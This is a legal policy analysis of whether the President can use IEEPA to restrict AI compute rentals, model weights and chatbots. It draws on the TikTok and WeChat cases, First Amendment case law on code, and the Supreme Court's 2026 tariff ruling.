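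LawAI notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has gotten companies to delete AI models built with illegally collected data, but through settlements the companies agreed to. In an IEEPA case, officials could get most of the benefit of deletion by freezing the weights on the provider's servers, and they could reverse the freeze if it was a mistake.

### Openly released weights

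Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and an American start-up trains the model further on its own chips. The President might try to stop this training run by sanctioning the Chinese company and claiming that the company still has an interest in the weights.

The start-up could rely on *Van Loon*, because the Chinese company cannot recall the weights, change the start-up's copy or prevent the start-up from using it. If the company has given up all its rights to the weights, it is hard to see what interest it still has in them.

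The comparison with Tornado Cash is not exact, though, because nobody could switch off the Tornado Cash programs, whereas every copy of a model is a file on a machine that somebody controls. The start-up can delete its copy or lock other people out, so the copy is probably property. The dispute would then be about whether the Chinese company has an interest in it, a question the Fifth Circuit did not need to decide in *Van Loon*.

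The license could settle that dispute. Some developers publish weights but keep certain rights, such as the right to charge large commercial users. OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and copyrights, so a right to payment would give the government a much better argument. Commerce accepts a service contract as a foreign interest under the 2019 supply-chain order and might treat a license the same way.

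Even if Treasury could not restrict the weights, it could forbid Americans to pay the Chinese company for technical support or for access to a version on the company's servers. OFAC drew a similar distinction when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, telling Americans that they could still interact with the open-source code but could not use the mixing functions. The equivalent for an AI model would be to let people study the weights but not run them. Officials would struggle to enforce that rule against a start-up running the model on its own computers, and it would not affect people abroad who had already downloaded the file.

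## Do exemptions for information and free speech protect AI models and cloud services?

The exemptions protect some AI services much better than others. An IEEPA order that denied training compute to a foreign developer would probably survive a legal challenge, because renting out processors is different from exchanging information. An order that targeted a foreign chatbot for the content of its answers to Americans would probably fail. Model weights are harder to classify, and no court appears to have decided whether they count as information.

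### What section 1702(b) exempts

Section 1702(b) of the U.S. Code bars the President from using IEEPA to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" certain dealings. One exemption, from 1977, covers any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that transfers nothing of value. Another covers the import or export of "any information or informational materials", whether commercial or not and "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

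Congress added the information exemption in 1988, in an amendment named after Representative Howard Berman. The government had seized magazines and books arriving from embargoed countries, and Treasury had restricted how Americans could pay for informational materials from Cuba. The 1988 text protected publications, films, photographs, tapes and similar items. In 1994 Congress added the word "information", the phrase about format and medium, and new examples, including CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania quoted the congressional report on the 1994 change, which says that no embargo may restrict trade in information that the First Amendment protects.

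The exemption does not cover certain exports that the government already controls under other laws, though this exception does not apply to imports. The excluded exports are items controlled for national security under the old Export Administration Act, items controlled for foreign policy reasons if the control promotes nonproliferation or counterterrorism, and material whose disclosure the espionage laws prohibit.

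ECRA, the 2018 export control law, repealed the relevant sections of the older export control act, but section 1702(b) still refers to them. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a commentary on sanctions rules, notes that the new act may indirectly affect the exemption's scope. A developer could argue that a control under ECRA doesn't remove an item from the exemption, because the exception to it refers only to the older act. The government would reply that ECRA replaced that act and that Congress did not mean to widen the exemption.

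An earlier case favors the government. Casey and colleagues note that in 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld rules under which export-controlled software does not qualify as informational material. At the time, IEEPA was keeping the controls of the lapsed Export Administration Act in force.

### The TikTok and WeChat bans

On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed IEEPA orders against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would prohibit. For TikTok, it barred American companies from:

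- distributing or updating the app through an app store, from September 27
- hosting it on their servers, from November 12
- speeding up its delivery through content delivery networks, from November 12
- carrying its traffic under direct contracts, from November 12
- using its code or functions in other software in the United States, from November 12

Courts have come closest to reviewing a compute ban in cases about the bans on hosting and content delivery. Like a compute ban, those bans require American infrastructure companies to stop serving a foreign-owned customer.

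WeChat users sued in California, TikTok and its parent company ByteDance sued in Washington, D.C., and three TikTok video creators sued in Philadelphia. All three groups won preliminary injunctions.

| Date in 2020 | Case | What the court blocked | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 19 | *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* | The WeChat prohibitions | First Amendment |
| September 27 | *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* | The TikTok app-store ban | IEEPA's exemptions |
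| October 30 | *Marland v. Trump* | All the TikTok prohibitions | The information exemption |
| December 7 | *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* | All the TikTok prohibitions | Both exemptions, and Commerce's failure to consider an alternative |

#### TikTok's first victory

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government argued that it was only prohibiting transactions between businesses and had done nothing to TikTok's users. In his September ruling, Judge Carl Nichols replied that the users' videos, photographs and news were informational materials. He found that the "purpose and effect" of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users to zero, which at least indirectly regulated those materials. He added that Congress had protected "commercial" information, so the government could not avoid the exemption by targeting commercial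 dealings.

The government also argued that some messages on TikTok had economic value, and that all of them benefited TikTok. Judge Nichols agreed about some messages but rejected the broader argument, because even a letter has some value to the mail carrier, and Congress had plainly meant to protect letters.

The government's best argument was about consequences. It warned that TikTok's reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" in which a foreign government could dominate the country's data services. Judge Nichols saw "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute. The phrase became the title of an analysis by Jeydel and Egan (2021), *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*

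#### Effect or aim?

The two later TikTok rulings used different tests for indirect regulation, and the difference matters for AI. In *Marland*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone looked at the effect of the prohibitions, which would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with each other and with over 600 million users abroad. She accepted that some burdens on information might be too "tangential" to count as indirect regulation, but found that this one was not.

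In December 2020, Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*. He reasoned that an order indirectly regulates information if controlling information is one of its goals, even if the order mentions only servers or payments. If the government is pursuing something else, any harm to the flow of information is an incidental burden, which the exemption permits. The President's order and the memorandum on which Commerce had relied named two goals: keeping Americans' data out of China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States. Both involved text, images, video and audio.

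He illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. The government might be able to shut the newspaper down for smuggling drugs with its papers. But if the government's aim was to keep out Russian propaganda, it could not use IEEPA to stop banks, ink suppliers or hosting companies from serving the *Times*.

The test came from *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 case about an American who imported Cuban political posters and wanted to travel to Cuba for that business. The D.C. Circuit upheld the travel restrictions because they were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and make a political statement against its government, not to stop the posters.

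#### WeChat and the end of the cases

Judge Laurel Beeler's WeChat injunction applied nationwide, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and rested on the Constitution. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, partly because China blocks other apps. As Casey and colleagues recount, she accepted the government's significant interest in protecting Americans' data. But the government had only modest evidence about WeChat itself and had obvious alternatives, such as keeping the app off government devices.

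The government appealed all three cases. In June 2021, President Biden revoked the TikTok and WeChat orders in Executive Order 14034, and the appeals courts dismissed the cases that summer without deciding what the exemptions mean. The rulings can therefore persuade other judges but don't bind them.

### Renting raw compute

Suppose the President forbids American cloud companies to rent large clusters to Alder, the developer from the earlier example, which is training a model to attack power grids. Alder could argue that the data and commands it sends into the United States, and the results it receives back, are all information. But the same is true of nearly all computer services, and Congress can hardly have meant to exempt them all.

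The order would probably pass both tests from the TikTok cases. It would aim to prevent an attack on the grid, and it would stop a model from being created rather than close a channel that people were already using to share information.

Another argument comes from Treasury's sanctions rules, under which the exemption does not cover materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions", or services that help someone create them. Training compute helps to create a model, so it would fall outside the exemption even if the finished model counted as information. The Third Circuit upheld this rule in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), but Judge Nichols found it too broad, because a ban on services can still be aimed at information. His objection would not help Alder if the government was trying to stop hacking.

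The government could still lose the case through careless drafting. If a President borrowed the definition of a covered model from Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal, which mentions generating disinformation, Alder could argue that the order aimed partly to control speech, as the TikTok restrictions did.

A ban on all cloud services to a country would be legally riskier than one limited to large AI clusters. Foreign newspapers, film distributors and messaging services also rent American servers, and a judge who followed *Marland* would consider how the ban affected their readers and users. A threshold like the one in the November 2026 export rule would leave most of these businesses unaffected.

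### Stored data

A freeze on a cloud account also cuts the customer off from its files. If a foreign publisher keeps books and photographs on a server in Virginia, downloading them is an export of materials listed in the statute's exemption. The publisher would have a strong claim if the government had frozen the account to keep the books from circulating. But if the publisher's owner was a sanctioned arms dealer, the government could argue that it was targeting the owner's property and that the loss of access to the books was incidental.

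Other data looks less like the examples in the statute. In its 2025 rule on bulk data, the Justice Department limited the exemption to expressive material and excluded technical or functional data. On that reading, the exemption doesn't protect a database of genetic sequences or phone locations. The department has good reason to prefer a narrow reading, because its rule is meant to keep Americans' data out of China, one of the two goals that led courts to block the TikTok ban.

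However, the statute says "any information" and doesn't mention expression. A court would not have to defer to the department, but it might agree with it because the listed items are mostly things that people read, watch or listen to.

Alder's training data would probably include a lot of published text, and Alder could claim the exemption for that text. The claim would help little if Alder had kept a copy at home. The partly trained weights would matter much more to Alder.

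### What a model produces

Chatbots produce text, and other models produce images and video. The exemption would clearly protect the same words if a foreign newspaper printed them. A President who banned a Chinese chatbot to keep propaganda from Americans would therefore face the same objection that defeated the TikTok ban. Justifying the ban as data protection might not help, because Judge Nichols also treated the export of users' text and images as protected.

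The government's best reply is that a chatbot's answers do not yet exist when the customer subscribes. TikTok avoided this problem in September 2020 by showing that users could film videos elsewhere and post them later, but a chatbot usually composes each answer on request. The defendant in *Amirnazmi* had marketed chemical engineering software to organizations in Iran. Casey and colleagues describe that software as "dynamic", a word that fits a chatbot at least as well. A court in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, might therefore have to accept the government's argument, but judges elsewhere could follow Judge Nichols instead.

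The exemption for personal communications is less useful to an AI company than it was to TikTok. TikTok carried messages between people, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that only value passing between the participants counts against the exemption. When a customer pays for a chatbot, the company being paid also produces the answers, so value passes between the participants. A free chatbot avoids that problem, but its owner would still have to persuade a judge that talking to software is "personal" communication.

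AI agents raise a further problem because they can take actions as well as answer questions. Logging in to a water company's control system and opening a valve, for example, is unlike anything a newspaper does. The government could more easily defend an order limited to such actions than one that also blocked ordinary conversations with an AI model.

### Model weights

In its discussion of the First Amendment, LawAI argues that weights are purely functional because they "tell a computer what to do" and people cannot read them. The government could use the same argument against the exemption. A file of several hundred billion numbers does not resemble a film or a poster, and unlike a digital film, opening it on a computer doesn't give people anything to watch.

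A developer would answer that Congress protected information in any format, and that its list of examples included CD-ROMs, which often held software. Weights also record information, namely what a model learned from its training data. One version of OFAC's definition, in *Information and informational materials*, supports this argument because it excludes certain export-controlled items, "including software" that is not publicly available. OFAC would have little need for that exclusion if software could never qualify. The exclusion also suggests that the argument is stronger for weights anyone can download than for weights a company keeps secret.

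Model weights meet the requirement that materials be fully created more easily than a chatbot's answers do. A finished model is a complete file before anyone sends it, and so is a checkpoint from an unfinished training run. But if the seller promises to keep training the model for the buyer, the later versions do not exist yet, and the government could probably prohibit that part of the deal.

It also matters whether model weights are entering or leaving the country. When they are leaving, the government can try to use the exception for controlled exports. Commerce would first have to restore the specific control on weights that it removed in November 2026. Once it did, it could block the export under ECRA and would have little need for IEEPA.

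The exception covers only exports, so it does not apply to imported weights. If a court decided that weights were information, the President could not use IEEPA to stop Cedar, the American company in the earlier example, from bringing a checkpoint home from Norway. The President also could not use it to ban Americans from downloading the weights that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish. The 2019 supply-chain order could not support such a ban either, because it rests on the same statute.

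The President could still punish theft. In 2014, Congress let him use IEEPA against people who engage in economic or industrial espionage in cyberspace, which could include hackers who stole a model's weights. Judge Nichols accepted espionage as a legitimate target but held that the 2014 provision did not create an exception to section 1702(b). Treasury could therefore freeze the hackers' bank accounts without settling whether the stolen weights were information.

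### Does the First Amendment protect code and weights?

The First Amendment applies whichever statute the government uses, so it could limit an order that IEEPA permits. Foreign organizations operating abroad cannot claim its protection, so an American cloud company, researcher or user would have to bring any challenge, perhaps arguing for a right to receive information from abroad. The Supreme Court recognized such a right in 1965, when it struck down restrictions on mail delivery of communist propaganda.

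In the 1990s, the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. A district court ruled in 1996 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide it again.

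Other courts gave code less protection. In 1996 a judge in Washington let the State Department restrict the export of a disk of encryption code, although anyone could export a printed book containing the same code. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. In 2001 the Second Circuit took a similar approach and upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

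Mark and Scher rely on these cases to distinguish a model's algorithms from its weights. Engineers write and discuss the algorithms, as cryptographers did with Snuffle. Mark and Scher see weights as closer to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. The Ninth Circuit did not extend protection to object code.

The comparison is sensible but incomplete. Researchers publish weights for others to study, and Mark and Scher themselves argue that Snuffle won protection because Bernstein used it in a "speech-like manner". A university team that released a small model with a paper would have a better case than a company selling access to a large one, because the company's customers value what the weights do, and courts have allowed the government to regulate that.

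Mark and Scher think outputs are more likely to be protected, as the speech of the person using the model. A ban on a chatbot would therefore raise a more serious constitutional question than a ban on training one. An order limiting access to processors would probably face at most intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to rules that burden speech while pursuing a goal unrelated to speech. The government would need an important interest and could not restrict much more speech than the goal required.

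### Sanctions on services to the International Criminal Court

First Amendment challenges to IEEPA sanctions have usually failed, especially when the challenger wanted to send money to a terrorist group. Challengers have done better when the forbidden service was itself speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2012 that OFAC could not stop an Oregon community group from coordinating its advocacy with a charity that OFAC had designated.

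The sanctions on the International Criminal Court raised the same issue. In July 2025, in *Smith v. Trump*, a federal judge in Maine issued a preliminary injunction against penalizing two American human rights advocates, who had stopped helping the court's prosecutor for fear of penalties. One of them, Matthew Smith, had given the prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The judge found that the sanctions order probably restricted far more speech than it needed to shield Americans and allies, because it also barred help with unrelated cases. She left the sanctions otherwise in place. A judge in New York had ruled similarly in January 2021 on an earlier order against the court.

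These rulings would help an American scientist who wanted to advise a sanctioned foreign AI laboratory on safety or write a paper with its staff, but they would help a cloud company much less. Smith offered his own knowledge and arguments, while a company that rents out processors or runs an email service, as Microsoft did for the prosecutor, mostly supplies equipment for other people's speech. The company might have a stronger case if its American customers joined it and explained what they could no longer say or read.

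Technical advice can also lose its protection. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in 2019. A federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the charges against him and, according to Casey and colleagues, left a jury to decide whether his talk was part of a conspiracy to help North Korea evade sanctions. Griffith later pleaded guilty. An engineer who taught a sanctioned laboratory to hide its use of American chips would be in much the same position.

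### TikTok's defeat in 2025

In April 2024, Congress passed a separate law that prohibited American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to prevent China from using the app to collect data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what people said on TikTok. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's predictions, even though they were uncertain.

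The government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating which videos Americans saw. The Court did not rely on that reason because it concluded Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the government's reason.

The decision would help the government defend an order against Alder, since preventing attacks on the grid has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. It would offer less support for banning a chatbot over its political bias. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and it deferred partly because Congress had studied TikTok and written a specific law. A President who acted alone, with little evidence in the record, might get less deference, as the WeChat case suggests.

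*Garland* also did not weaken section 1702(b). The exemptions limit the President's power under IEEPA, and the 2024 law did not rely on that power. Protecting Americans' data could therefore justify the law under the Constitution in 2025, even though the same reason had failed under IEEPA in 2020. The President can apply the 2024 law to other large apps that foreign adversaries control, but only if users can view content that other users have posted. An ordinary chatbot does not show users each other's posts, so banning one for its answers would probably require a new act of Congress.

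## What did the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling change?

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let the President impose tariffs. Under the same reasoning, he could not use the Act to raise money by charging foreign customers for access to American compute. He can still cut those customers off, and language in the opinion would help the government defend such a ban. A licensing system for AI training is more doubtful, partly because the justices in the majority disagreed about how clearly Congress must grant a sweeping new power.

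### The tariffs and the lawsuits

No President had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025. That February, President Trump announced duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China, citing an emergency over illegal drugs. In April he declared another emergency, over the trade deficit, and set a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country. He changed the rates often, and the combined rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Reed Smith's *SCOTUS Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs Leaves Refund Question Open* lists tariffs on goods from Brazil and India among those the ruling invalidated.

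Two small businesses sued over the tariffs in a federal district court in Washington, D.C. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, a federal court that specializes in customs disputes. Both groups won. The Supreme Court took the cases together and decided that only the trade court could hear these challenges. It therefore ordered the dismissal of the district court case, *Learning Resources*, which gives the ruling its name, and ruled against the tariffs in the trade court case, *Trump v. V.O.S. Selections*.

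### Why "regulate" does not include "tax"

The government relied on two words in IEEPA's central sentence, which lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. It needed authority from a statute because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and the government conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, began by noting that a tariff is a tax on imports. He added that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, may regulate the trading of shares but may not tax it. IEEPA also lets the President regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so part of the Act would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing.

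The other verbs in the sentence supported the same conclusion. The Court counted nine, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and found that each describes a way of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who do business with them. None of them raises revenue. Justice Kagan noted in a separate opinion that nine verbs and 11 kinds of transaction make 99 possible powers, and that on the government's reading only "regulate importation" would raise money.

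Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that it makes little sense to let the President block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them. The majority answered that a tariff differs from a ban "in kind, not degree", because it takes money from American importers for the Treasury. One practical reason for the distinction is that a President who could collect taxes under an emergency would have a financial motive to prolong it, whereas a ban raises no revenue.

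The dissent's historical evidence was stronger. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports, and in 1975 an appeals court upheld it under wording in the Trading with the Enemy Act that Congress reused in IEEPA in 1977. The majority replied that one cautious decision by an intermediate court had not settled what the words meant.

The Supreme Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. It also called *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian assets case, "exceedingly narrow". In that case, the Court had found support in the general tenor of IEEPA and other laws for suspending Americans' lawsuits against Iran, even though their text did not authorize it. The government will now find it harder to defend an order about AI by appealing to IEEPA's general tenor. The part of *Dames & Moore* about transferring frozen assets is a safer precedent because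 it rested on IEEPA's text.

### How the justices divided

Only the parts of the Chief Justice's opinion that six justices joined are binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) shows which justices joined each part.

| Position | Justices | Binding on lower courts? |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulate" in IEEPA does not include taxing | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |
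| The major questions doctrine also rules out the tariffs | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No |
| Ordinary reading of the statute is enough, without that doctrine | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No |
| IEEPA clearly authorizes tariffs, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | No (dissent) |

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive branch must show clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court had earlier relied on the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Roberts thought the tariffs raised a larger question, since the government itself claimed they would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. He also found it significant that no President had read IEEPA to allow tariffs in nearly half a century.

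Roberts refused to exempt emergency laws from the major questions doctrine. He wrote that the President has some foreign affairs powers of his own, but that imposing tariffs in peacetime is not one of them. He left open how the doctrine would apply to other powers.

Gorsuch and Barrett, the two justices who joined him, disagreed about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that Congress must speak clearly before it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it as a way of reading words in context, so less obvious clues can be enough. The difference could matter for AI, because a President who wanted to license training runs could point to contextual clues but not to any sentence in IEEPA that mentions computing.

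Kagan reached the same result from the statute's wording, its other provisions and Congress's usual practice of granting tariff powers with caps, time limits or required investigations. Gorsuch complained that this closely resembled the major questions doctrine. Kagan denied it, but she too counted the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff against the President. A new use of the Act is therefore harder to defend under either method. Jackson also consulted the committee reports, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

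#### The dissenters on foreign affairs

Kavanaugh argued that the Supreme Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. He reasoned that Congress deliberately writes such laws broadly because it cannot foresee what a President will face abroad. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs cases: the three dissenters, plus Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who in his view do not recognize it at all.

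That count is fair for the doctrine, but it does not mean the President would get six votes. Kagan's group voted against the tariffs without relying on the doctrine, and they could do the same with an order on compute.

Thomas wrote separately about how much power Congress may delegate. In his view, Congress can give the President wide control over foreign trade, but not the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. He included the regulation of interstate commerce in that restricted power. His theory would support a President's restrictions on foreign cloud customers but weaken the case for licensing American companies' domestic training runs.

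### Must an order "deal with" the threat?

The President may use IEEPA only to "deal with" the threat he has declared. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade cited this limit as a separate ground for striking down the tariffs imposed over drug trafficking. It required a direct link between the action and the problem, as when a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river. A duty on lawful goods does not intercept drugs. The government argued that the tariffs pressured Canada, Mexico and China to act against traffickers, but the court considered that too indirect.

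The Supreme Court did not reach this question. Kavanaugh noted the omission and considered the argument insubstantial. The trade court's reading can still persuade other judges, but the Supreme Court's opinion does not endorse it.

A strict version of the test would be hard to reconcile with sanctions, which often work by applying pressure. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court described frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip" for dealing with a hostile country. A judge might accept pressure on the people responsible for a threat but reject a burden on unrelated trade.

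Most emergency orders about compute should pass even the strict test. An order that stops American providers from renting chips to Alder, the developer in the earlier example, directly interrupts the training that threatens the power grid. An order that cut off every university and hospital in Alder's home country, in the hope that its government would restrain Alder, would have a weaker case because it would work only by pressuring that government. A cloud ban meant to win concessions over rare earth exports would be weaker still, unless the President had declared an emergency about rare earths.

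### A ban on foreign cloud accounts

The ruling supports a ban on American providers renting chips to foreign developers. When the Supreme Court explained what IEEPA's verbs allow, it gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example and cited a 1995 order against people who threatened the Middle East peace process. A chip rental ban fits the opinion's description of controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and it would raise no revenue. Treasury has also banned quantum computing and software services to Russia, so the government has earlier examples to cite, which it lacked for tariffs.

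A cap on how many chips a foreign customer may rent should also be lawful. It resembles an import quota, which Kagan gave as a natural use of the power to regulate. Kavanaugh warned that the major questions doctrine could logically threaten quotas too, since they rest on the same words as tariffs and can affect the economy even more. But Roberts did not apply the doctrine to quotas, and only two justices joined his discussion of it.

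A court could still strike down a ban after the ruling. A judge could find that the ban violated IEEPA's exemptions or reached property with no foreign interest, and neither issue was before the Court. An order against all foreign customers would also be far broader than the Russian bans, so a challenger could argue that it relies on a new power with enormous economic effects.

### A fee or a share of revenue

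If the President let foreign developers keep renting American chips on the condition that the provider pay the Treasury 15 percent of what they spend, a $200 million contract would generate $30 million for the government. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to a similar arrangement under export controls, in which they would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses.

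The ruling almost certainly forbids such a fee under IEEPA, because the Supreme Court said that none of the statute's authorities includes a power to raise revenue. Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* likewise describes the distinction between regulating and taxing as the core of the opinion. The government could correctly point out that the precise holding concerns imports, while the fee would apply to the "use" of property or to "transactions" in it, but the Court's statement about revenue covers those powers too.

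Officials might try calling the charge a license fee. IEEPA lets the President act through licenses, and Kavanaugh observed in a footnote that a business may have to pay license fees that can be equivalent to tariffs. In *Algonquin* (1976), the Court upheld license fees on imported oil under a different trade law. The 2026 majority declined to extend that decision to IEEPA because that law had broader wording and referred to duties, but it did not say whether IEEPA allows any license fees.

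A court might therefore uphold a fee that only covered the cost of processing an application. If the government spent $20,000 checking who owned a customer, a $20,000 charge would look like payment for that work. A $30 million charge on the same customer would look like a tax, because it would depend on the size of the contract rather than the cost of the check.

The constitutional ban on export taxes might be another obstacle, since a provider that rents chips to a customer abroad is selling to a foreigner. In 1998 the Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo instead of reflecting the services the exporter used. A 15 percent share of cloud revenue has the same defect. But the Constitution protects "articles" exported from a state, and a court might decide that rented computing time is a service, not an article.

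An unlawful fee might still last for a while, because a provider that earned $170 million from the contract after the fee might rather pay it than face a lawsuit and a ban.

### A general licensing scheme for AI training

The ruling doesn't settle whether the President can use IEEPA to require licenses, and the answer probably depends on whom the requirement covers. Requiring licenses for foreign customers who rent very large clusters has good support in IEEPA's text, which lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". OFAC has also issued sanctions licenses for decades. Justice Barrett could treat the word "licenses" as the kind of clue she looks for.

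Making the license depend on a safety evaluation of the model would be newer. The government could argue that if the President may ban a sale, he may also allow it on conditions. The Supreme Court rejected that argument for tariffs because it saw taxing as a different kind of power. The argument should work better for a safety condition, which restricts a transaction without raising money.

Opponents would probably cite the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote use of American technology. They could argue that the House would have had little reason to pass the bill in January 2026 if IEEPA already allowed such licensing. The government could reasonably reply that the bill would create a permanent power that doesn't require an emergency. The bill is also still pending in the Senate, so it is weak evidence that Congress has rejected the idea.

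A scheme that covered American companies training models on their own chips would be in much more trouble. It would usually fail before a court reached the major questions doctrine, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property. If the government found some slight foreign interest in every data center, each group of justices would have its own reason for doubt:

- Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably see a major new power over a large domestic industry and ask for clear authorization.
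- Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could ask whether Congress would plausibly have placed such a scheme in a law about foreign property.
- Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito could not easily rely on their foreign affairs exception, which depends on the difference between external and internal matters.

Kavanaugh also listed four questions that the Supreme Court asks in major questions cases. The first is whether officials have found an unexpected power in an old statute, and here they would be using a 1977 sanctions law to supervise domestic research. Another is whether earlier administrations read the law the same way, and no President appears to have used IEEPA to license American research. Whether the power suits the officials using it is a closer call, because Commerce already licenses exports of AI chips. The last question is whether the wording is too obscure for so large a power. The word "licenses"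 is plain enough, but the statute ties it to foreign property.

The hardest cases lie between these two schemes. For example, an American developer might train on its own chips with a loan from a Japanese bank, or build a model for a foreign customer. The tariff case did not require the justices to decide how much foreign involvement IEEPA requires, so lower courts will still have to rely on older decisions such as *Global Relief*.

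### IEEPA since the ruling

In February 2026 the administration replaced part of what it had lost by imposing a 10 percent worldwide tariff under a different law, a statute on balance-of-payments deficits that caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. The new tariff could not last beyond July unless Congress extended it. The Court of International Trade ruled against this tariff too, according to Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*. On June 11 an appeals court let the government keep collecting it while the litigation continued, ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports. These cases concern the limits of the balance-of-payments statute and do not extend or narrow the ruling on IEEPA.

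The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, sent *V.O.S. Selections* back to the trade court on March 2 to handle refunds of the old tariffs. *Forthwith* (Crouch, 2026) cites an estimate of $175 billion in IEEPA tariff collections and suggests that this could be the largest refund obligation in American history. The risk of repayment gives a future President another reason to avoid a compute fee.

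The United States has continued to use IEEPA for sanctions, including this year's tighter restrictions on Iran. No court appears to have decided yet what the ruling means for IEEPA measures other than tariffs.

#### The August 2026 grid order

Executive Order 14420, the August order on foreign-made grid equipment, shows how the administration now writes new IEEPA programs. According to Baker McKenzie, it significantly expands a 2020 order. It forbids Americans to acquire, import, transfer or install equipment if the Secretary of Energy finds that the equipment comes from a covered foreign supplier and poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Martin (2026), in *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, counts 24 countries whose suppliers the order affects. Few of these countries besides China usually sell to the American power industry.

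The order contains no duty or fee. It lets the Secretary license transactions, approve them on condition that the parties reduce the risk, and publish a list of vendors who are exempt in advance. These are all ways of restricting transactions, so a challenger could make little use of the tariff ruling against them.

A President could copy much of this design for compute. Commerce could ban large rentals to risky foreign customers, publish a list of approved ones and license the rest on conditions. The grid order and the 2019 supply-chain order both count a foreigner's interest in a supply contract as enough. A foreign developer's interest in a cloud contract is arguably stronger, because the developer is the source of the threat.

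AI appears in the order only as part of its justification. The White House argues that the growth of data centers and AI has made the country more dependent on reliable electricity, so an attack on the grid would do more damage. A ban on devices with hidden remote access directly addresses that danger. The ban is less suited to the order's other concern, that foreign suppliers might one day stop delivering. A utility could argue that banning the equipment now would cause the shortage the President fears. The government would answer that the ban gives utilities time to find safer suppliers before a crisis.

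The tariff ruling does not settle whether IEEPA covers equipment that utilities already own outright. Before ordering a utility to disconnect or replace such equipment, the Secretary must consider whether the grid would stay reliable and whether secure replacements exist. The Secretary may also phase in the requirement.

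## How can an IEEPA order be challenged, and how quickly?

A cloud provider or AI developer that receives an IEEPA order can sue the same day, but it has to obey the order while the case continues. Chinese companies that won early rulings against similar restrictions usually waited about two months for them, roughly as long as the 58-day training run described earlier. They won because the government's evidence about them was weak. Judges almost never question whether the emergency is real, and Congress has found emergencies very hard to end.

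### Whom to sue

Suppose Treasury designates Alder, the foreign developer from the earlier example, and its American provider has to cut it off. Either company can sue, because Alder loses its service and the provider loses a customer. They would name Treasury and the officials who enforce the order as defendants. Courts very rarely issue orders against a President personally, so suing him too would achieve little.

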